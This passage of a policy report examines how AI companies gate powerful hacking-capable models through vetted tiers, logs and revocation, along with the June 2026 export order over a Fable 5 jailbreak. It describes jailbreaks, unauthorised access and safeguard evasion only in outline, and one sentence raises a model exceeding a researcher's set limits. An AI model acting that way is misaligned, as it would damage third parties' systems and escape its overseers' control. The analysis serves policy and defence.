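Anyone, including criminals, could buy a Clipper phone, whereas tiered access limits who can use an unrestricted AI model. Like an export limit, tiered access fails when the wrong person gets the product. Clipper's collapse is therefore poor evidence that companies will be unable to restrict a model to vetted users.

Abelson and colleagues' argument about custodians is more relevant to the records that companies keep to run the tiers, where it applies with little change. A thief who had both Anthropic's 30-day logs and its identity-check records could learn who tests which power company's defences and what holes they found last week. The records are valuable because they are all in one place, and the users cannot protect them.

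Governments can also become custodians if they get early access to a model to test it. Testers who use the model on the company's servers will collect prompts that get past its safeguards. If they receive a copy of the weights instead, a thief has a second place to steal them from. Either the prompts or the weights would be more useful to an attacker than a single unit key, which exposed only one phone's calls.

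Key escrow would have let a third party understand calls that had been private to two people with ordinary encrypted phones. An AI provider already has to read a request to answer it, so a log only lengthens the time during which a thief, an employee or a court can obtain what the provider has seen. A Clipper unit key lasted as long as the phone, but a log can be deleted after 30 days. This limits the damage much as destroying a session key after a call does, except that the period is a month and users have to trust the provider to delete the log.

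A provider can also search its records for stolen accounts or attacks in progress. This helps keep the wrong people out of the tier and may protect customers whose accounts have been stolen. Without records, the provider would have to rely on what its classifiers caught at the time. Escrowed Clipper keys, by contrast, went unused until the police had a warrant, and they did not benefit the phone's owner.

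Blaze's forged field has no close equivalent either, because the provider writes the log on its own machines, so the user cannot replace it with a false one. NIST mentioned a simpler trick, encrypting a message before Clipper encrypted it again, and this has a partial equivalent. An AI user has to make the request clear enough for the model to answer, but can still hide the reason for it, as the hacker in Ethiopia did when he claimed to have authorisation.

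Clipper's poor sales may be the most useful warning. Buyers could get encryption without a custodian holding the keys, and very few people outside the government chose Clipper. A bank that wants Mythos today must let Anthropic keep records of its use, because no equally strong model is available without that condition. If an open-weight model of similar ability appeared, the bank could run it on its own computers without revealing its security weaknesses to the provider. Customers with the most sensitive systems would have the most reason to switch, and the provider would then know less about how people were using such models.

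## Can AI companies keep their strongest models to vetted users?

AI companies can restrict a hosted model far better than software companies could restrict strong encryption, but unauthorised people can still get in. In April 2026 a handful of them got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and used it for at least two weeks. By all accounts they used the model on its provider's servers and never had a copy of the weights. Anthropic could therefore have cut them off as soon as it knew about them, whereas Netscape had no way to cut off people who had installed Fortify.

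### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It wanted to judge users as well as requests. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation to a higher level of access. Shah and colleagues had proposed vetted access for Google DeepMind in 2025, but as a strategy rather than a working programme.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused to write a program exploiting the flaw for an unverified user but wrote one for a verified user. It refused to run the attack on a live website even for the verified user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for people who defend critical infrastructure, ran it. Nothing in the request proved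 that the user had permission to attack the website, so OpenAI had to rely on what it had learned about the user beforehand. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

In August the company reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which remove different obstacles. Blue members used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the classifiers that screen everyone else's security requests. The model could still refuse because of its own training. Red members got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered requests for advanced attack techniques:

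| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI designed this test and chose requests near the dangerous end. Blue is more useful for everyday work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. But a team that needed to build attacks gained almost nothing from Blue and had to get access to Red.

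Since November, OpenAI has required even organisations in Red to get separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as Critical on its own scale, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In the company's tests, GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

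Individuals can apply only for Blue, so their access has not kept up as the models have improved. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but its members still get OpenAI's standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship.

### From Glasswing to an application form

Anthropic started with a short list of large organisations. Members at the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). Anthropic set the security criteria for joining and never published a full list of members. In June it added about 150 organisations from 15 countries, in industries such as power and healthcare, but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The title of Axios'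 *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) sums up the power this gave the two companies.

In its announcement *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic conceded that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. The release is consistent with that concession because the hard problem was building safeguards both strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) makes clear that the company gave up some precision to release Fable quickly.

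Fable and Mythos are still one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both at the same price. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

James Wilson worries that one jailbreak of Fable could give people access to Mythos. This worry applies less to a separately trained model such as GPT-6 Cyber, to the extent that its training adds skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber's training seems to have added only a little. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on one difficult test of writing attacks, under the standard limit on the number of steps.

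Anthropic has also tried restricting the model's output. In August it put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in a customer's code, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Users receive a description of the flaw or a suggested repair, and the model rejects requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. A company can therefore benefit from Mythos without being able to direct it freely. A description of an unrepaired flaw is still useful to an attacker, so Anthropic has to care whose code the customer submits.

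In October, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. A freelance researcher can now apply with a passport and a phone camera, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In April, only about 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic could use Mythos. Now that every tier includes Mythos 5.2, the main question is how many of the model's cyber safeguards Anthropic will lift for an approved user.

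The rules for security work at the end of November were:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models | Identity check; a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber; fewer refusals on Astra | Stronger verification; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
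| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis; checking whether suspected flaws are real | Identity or business check |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Building attack tools; attacking systems with permission | Evidence of professional work; background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | In-depth review with the US government |

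Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, because approval for security work leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards switched on.

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence that is much harder to fake than anything VeriSign asked of a website in 1997. A small security firm, for example, must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and produce a recent contract, test report or client reference. The security rules are softer because Anthropic relies partly on organisations' own attestations that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use.

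Both companies also try to stop customers from passing access on. OpenAI prohibits resale and any use of Daybreak in products for outside customers. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Mythos on clients' behalf, as long as the clients see only finished work and never send requests to the model themselves.

### The April leak

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that members of a private online chat group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, while Anthropic was announcing Glasswing. They got in through a contractor's environment, and one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. They used the model continuously from then on and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later.

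Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access. The wording suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic's own monitoring had missed the group. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group had been building simple websites and that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its systems. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

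The group may have lasted so long partly because its use was innocent. A monitor that looks for attacks would not normally flag someone making a website. To catch these users, Anthropic would have had to check who they were, regardless of what they asked for.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If 5,000 people have access and each has one chance in a thousand of leaking it within a year, the probability that nobody does is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. Even at one chance in 5,000 each, a leak is more likely than not. These inputs are guesses, but small risks add up quickly as a company admits more people.

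Lindner went further and concluded that China must already have breached Mythos. That doesn't follow. A group that includes a contractor has an advantage that a foreign agency may lack, though an agency has other ways to gain access.

A leak of this kind also does less damage than a leak of software. A single posted copy of PGP could be copied worldwide indefinitely, whereas leaked access to a hosted model serves a few people until the provider notices and can cut them all off at once.

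### Custody, logs and revocation

Unlike an exporter of encryption, the provider of a hosted model keeps three powers, each of which can fail:

| Power | What the provider can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Decide which safeguards apply, and change them later | Someone copies the weights |
| Logs | Find misuse that the classifiers missed | Nobody keeps or reads the log, or the misuse looks like ordinary work |
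| Revocation | Cut off one user or everyone | The provider doesn't know whom to cut off, or the user already has what they came for |

Preventing theft matters most, because the provider can't log what someone does with a stolen copy or revoke their access to it. OpenAI says it isolates GPT-6 Astra more strictly than earlier models, encrypts the saved copies and monitors everything the model does inside the company. ITPro quotes the company on its controls over what data can leave its network and its programme for detecting disloyal staff. These descriptions show that OpenAI takes theft seriously, but not whether its defences would stop a capable intelligence service.

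Providers also share custody of model weights with cloud companies. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced that government security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in a part of Amazon's cloud built for work under the US arms export regulations, which once classed encryption as a munition. Each additional site that holds the weights is presumably another place where a thief could try to steal them.

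The companies have chosen to allow gaps in their logs. Anthropic normally requires customers in the cyber programme to let it retain their data, but those who already have an exemption can use Mythos for internal work without data retention. Anthropic is also developing a system that would run automated checks on records held in the customer's own cloud. This would reduce the danger of storing everyone's security weaknesses in one place, but Anthropic would depend more on the automated checks because its staff would have less to search when a check missed something.

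The programme normally requires that Anthropic's staff be able to review requests that automated checks have flagged, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet allow this. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers whose data it would not have kept anyway because they have an exemption. These customers may well be trustworthy, but if someone stole one of their accounts, Anthropic would have little to examine afterwards.

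Anthropic can revoke access quickly, as it did when it suspended Fable and Mythos for everyone after the June order. It can also narrow or withdraw any customer's access at its sole discretion. If a company exceeds the user limit for one of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces in Anthropic's console automatically lose their special access until the number of users comes down.

But revoking access prevents only future use. A program the model has already written to exploit a flaw keeps working after the account closes, just as a cipher kept working once it was exported. An attacker with a particular target may need only one successful session.

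### False alarms and missed attacks

A classifier has a wider safety margin if it blocks requests that look less suspicious. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more requests from honest users.

Suppose a public model receives 100,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. The figures below are invented to show how the trade-off works.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
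| Attackers' requests blocked | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 999 of 99,900 (1%) | 9,990 of 99,900 (10%) |

The wider margin stops 15 more malicious requests and refuses 8,991 more legitimate ones, or about 600 for each extra malicious request stopped. That may be worth it if one successful attack can shut down a hospital. But if the provider vets its users so that only one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, the same widening would refuse about 60,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stopped. The statistical case for access tiers is that vetted users include far fewer attackers, so the provider can use a narrower margin for them even though the classifier is no more accurate.

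The evidence on false alarms comes mostly from companies and their frustrated customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's average for Fable 5, under 5 per cent of sessions, is a poor guide to the rate for people who do security work, since most users presumably never ask about security.

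In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the security blogger van de Meer (2026) describes a programming session on 26 September in which a classifier labelled his work as cybersecurity, so Opus 5.5 stopped and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. According to the on-screen notice, the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to security. He learned from Anthropic's help pages that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious. He applied for verification the same day and got his access unlocked.

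Missed attacks are harder to count. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic reinstated Fable 5 in July with a new classifier, which the company said blocked the jailbreak behind the June order in over 99 per cent of cases. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figure covers only one technique, which it already knew about, and even a 1 per cent failure rate could matter to an attacker who tries hundreds of times. But repeated attempts give the provider a reason to close the account, if it is monitoring for them.

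The hacker in Ethiopia is a more sobering example because two providers' models rarely flagged him, though nobody knows how typical he was. Companies will probably feel more pressure to block less than to block more, since people whose work is wrongly blocked complain and successful attackers keep quiet.

### Borrowed accounts, insiders and stolen weights

Account security has improved most against outright theft. Individuals in Daybreak must sign in with a passkey or a physical key, which is much harder to steal from a distance than the passwords and texted codes that Daybreak doesn't accept. Anthropic requires customers to replace their programs' access codes at least every seven days, so a stolen code soon stops working. From 15 December, it will no longer accept such codes even in its lowest tier. OpenAI accepts connections to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

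None of this stops people from lending their access to a friend or selling it. Anthropic's higher tiers make that harder by requiring company-controlled devices. It is also risky for the lender, because the account can be traced to a named employer.

A vetted user who turns hostile is harder to detect, especially in the tiers for attack testing, where users are allowed to build attacks. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A dishonest team could lie, and the log of an unauthorised attack might look much like that of an authorised one. The main deterrent is that vetted users have given up their anonymity by providing the vendor with a passport and a work history, which people who downloaded Fortify or PGP had not done.

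Vetting users does not protect against a model that does something its user did not want. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry this risk of misalignment as well as a risk of misuse. When it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, the company said it had trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. A model that exceeds those limits while testing one company's defences could damage someone else's systems.

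Insiders at the provider and its contractors pose a separate problem because they may reach a model by routes that customers never see. The April group included a contractor. Checks on customers would not have stopped that group or prevented an earlier leak, when Anthropic revealed that Mythos existed by leaving details of it in an openly accessible database.

An insider could also help someone steal the weights, and that theft would do the most lasting harm. Hostile customers and people with borrowed accounts can use the model for a while, but only on servers where the provider can watch and intervene. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals, run the model for years and give copies to others. PGP ran on a home computer, but a stolen Mythos would need a lot of expensive hardware. The cost would keep it from most criminals at first, but a foreign government could afford it.

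## The June 2026 order against foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once, so a government with power over Anthropic can make it do so. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours nobody could use either model, and the controls lasted 18 days.

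### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and choose those partners together with officials. The order stated that its section on new models did not authorise mandatory licensing, but it left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

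The agencies were still working on the framework when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government the release date several times and that officials had not objected. But Lawfare cites an official who said that the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined.

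Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of models from every leading laboratory. At least five other companies called senior officials too. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon.

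Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to have a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

### Why Americans lost access too

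To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to find out every user's nationality. An internet address suggests where a person is, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a German student in Boston. A passport would not have been enough either, because US export rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens, so a German with a green card could use the models. Anthropic would have needed immigration papers from users it estimated at hundreds of millions of people.

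The company also had little room for mistakes. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that a company can face civil penalties for an unauthorised export even if a user tricked it, and that users can easily lie about who and where they are. Because the order took effect immediately, the only safe course was to switch both models off.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

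### What the jailbreak exposed

Both sides accepted that someone had got past some of Fable's safeguards. They disagreed about how much this had exposed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said the method broke through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

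Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a much smaller problem. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, it said, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

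On 30 June, after reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic published a fuller comparison in which several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, even its own older and smaller Haiku 4.5.

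Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, read an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models did not present, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Stamos works for an AI security company and had organised an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

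This is fairly good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing special, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker might have obtained by building on their method. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only one borderline kind of behaviour, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

If the jailbreak alone prompted the order, the government's treatment of other models is also hard to explain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that in April British government testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of request, which makes it more serious than a narrow one. Yet the US government imposed no export control on GPT-5.5. One possible reason is that Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, so a complete failure of Fable's safeguards would have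 released more dangerous abilities.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments came from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's reported view does not help the administration's case, although strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

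### The terms of the return

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved. The list solved the nationality problem because Anthropic only had to check that an organisation was approved and could disregard its workers' nationalities.

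Fable had to wait for a third letter. On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, at the cost of more false alarms in ordinary programming work. It also promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release
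- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and new patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research.

None of these published commitments involves checking anyone's nationality. Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals, the only thing the order had prohibited. Officials were reportedly worried about Chinese access to Mythos, but the settlement mostly dealt with what Fable would do for any user. Nationality seems to have mattered largely because export law gave the government power over foreign access.

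Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published after Fable's return scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets the same technique works on.
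- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak stays at level 0.

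Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon jailbreak would probably get level 0 too, since weaker models produced the same output. If Sacks's description was right, it belonged near the top of the scale. With a common scale, the two sides would have known which tests to run, but they would still have needed to trust whoever ran them. CNAS proposed four similar criteria, with the government running the tests. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and match the response to the risk.

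### The approved customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without an export order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limit, which it called a short-term step towards wider release. By August it was reporting test results for a public version.

The executive order had anticipated that companies and officials would voluntarily choose early users together. But after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, a request from Washington was difficult to refuse. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

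In 1996, the National Research Council committee proposed a list of approved companies for strong encryption, and a year later the government let certificate authorities check which websites qualified. Under both arrangements, officials set conditions that a company could try to meet. OpenAI's customers instead needed to be on a list that OpenAI had shown to the government, and they had no published test to pass.

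### The legal mechanism

The order rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, administers them under a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act. Two features of the regulations gave the June order its speed and reach:

- **The "is informed" letter** tells one company, privately, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS does not have to publish a rule or take comments first. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. Kessler said that they do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.
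- **The deemed export rule** covers controlled technology that never leaves the United States. Sharing it there with a foreigner counts as exporting it to the foreigner's own country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law regards the design as having gone to India.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows BIS to require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to restrict every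 foreign person, whatever their country.

Another difficulty was whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

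The government had at least two possible replies. The first is that a foreign laboratory can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

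The second reply is that an answer explaining how to build a controlled weapon is information, which the regulations can restrict regardless of who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four American developers with straightforward questions. Each model produced information that probably fell under the separate US controls on arms in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct.

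This second argument seems stronger than the first, but it justifies controlling only particular answers. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and, according to Mayer Brown, did not identify which controlled items their technology related to. To extend the argument to whole models, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

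Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority and asking the court to cancel the directive. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what the company had asked the court to stop.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS may control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network while in a different location from the item. BIS would still have to write rules on which items, countries and uses needed a licence.

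The bill's sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. But *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, notes that the bill could also affect how BIS interprets its power over AI models. If the bill became law, BIS could restrict remote use of a model without having to call that use an export, though it would still need to establish that the model was an item under its jurisdiction.

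Opponents of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). The House passed its bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not voted by the end of July, and Freshfields thought the bill might pass as part of the annual defence bill. In early December, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass export control legislation in the defence bill (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

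Meanwhile, in November, BIS used its existing powers to issue a rule restricting some remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a company to have a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to customers based in China or certain other countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that this narrows the old exemption for cloud services without abolishing it. Because the requirement applies to supplying the chips, BIS did not have to decide whether using them from abroad is an export, so the rule does little to settle the argument about Fable.

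### The order beside the licensing of the 1990s

| | Encryption licensing in the mid-1990s | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Encryption products that customers installed and kept | Two named models on their provider's servers |
| Whom it bound | Every American exporter of encryption | Anthropic |
| When it applied | Before a company could sell abroad | Three days after release |
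| How quickly it acted | Weeks or longer for each decision | Within hours |
| Effect on Americans | They could legally use strong encryption, but often got the weak version | They lost both models |
| Effect on users abroad | Copies already there kept working | Access stopped |
| How long it lasted | Until January 2000 for retail products | 18 days |

Hosting accounts for most of the difference in speed. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a warning that the shirt was a munition, and encouraged people to wear it across the border. Fortune (2026) recalled this protest when security experts campaigned for Fable's return. Anyone who wore the shirt abroad took with them a working cipher that no official could switch off. Because Fable was hosted, its users had no copy of the model to take abroad.

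The encryption rules harmed Americans indirectly and gradually, and many probably never noticed. When Fable disappeared, however, American customers knew the same evening and could complain immediately.

The June order was also easier to end. Sacks had named the repair of one flaw as a condition for lifting it, and Anthropic could do that in days. An encryption company in 1995 had no such repair to make, because the government objected to the strength of the product itself. The company could weaken the product, add key escrow or wait for the policy to change.

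## How soon rivals reach the same capability, and what a delay buys

The June order cut foreigners off from two American models, but US officials could not stop a foreign laboratory from building and publishing a similar one. Access tiers have the same limit, because they are useful only while outsiders have nothing comparable. Encryption controls hardly had such a period, since strong foreign products were on sale for most of the 1990s. For AI, several groups have measured the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match restricted ones, and their estimates for hacking range from about four to seven months.

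### Measuring the lag in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. The second was a set of attacks on simulated company networks. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. A ​complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish.

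GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it found in its internal tests in 2025.

AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks, and a model with the necessary hacking skills may still stall because it plans badly over long periods. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The bigger limitation is that the closed models in the comparison all predate April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. The July figures therefore gave no basis for predicting how soon an open-weight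 model would repeat those jumps.

At first it seemed that might take a while. On 16 July Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights within days. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test using The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Chrome. ExploitBench gives a model a flaw and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

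| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws taken to code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

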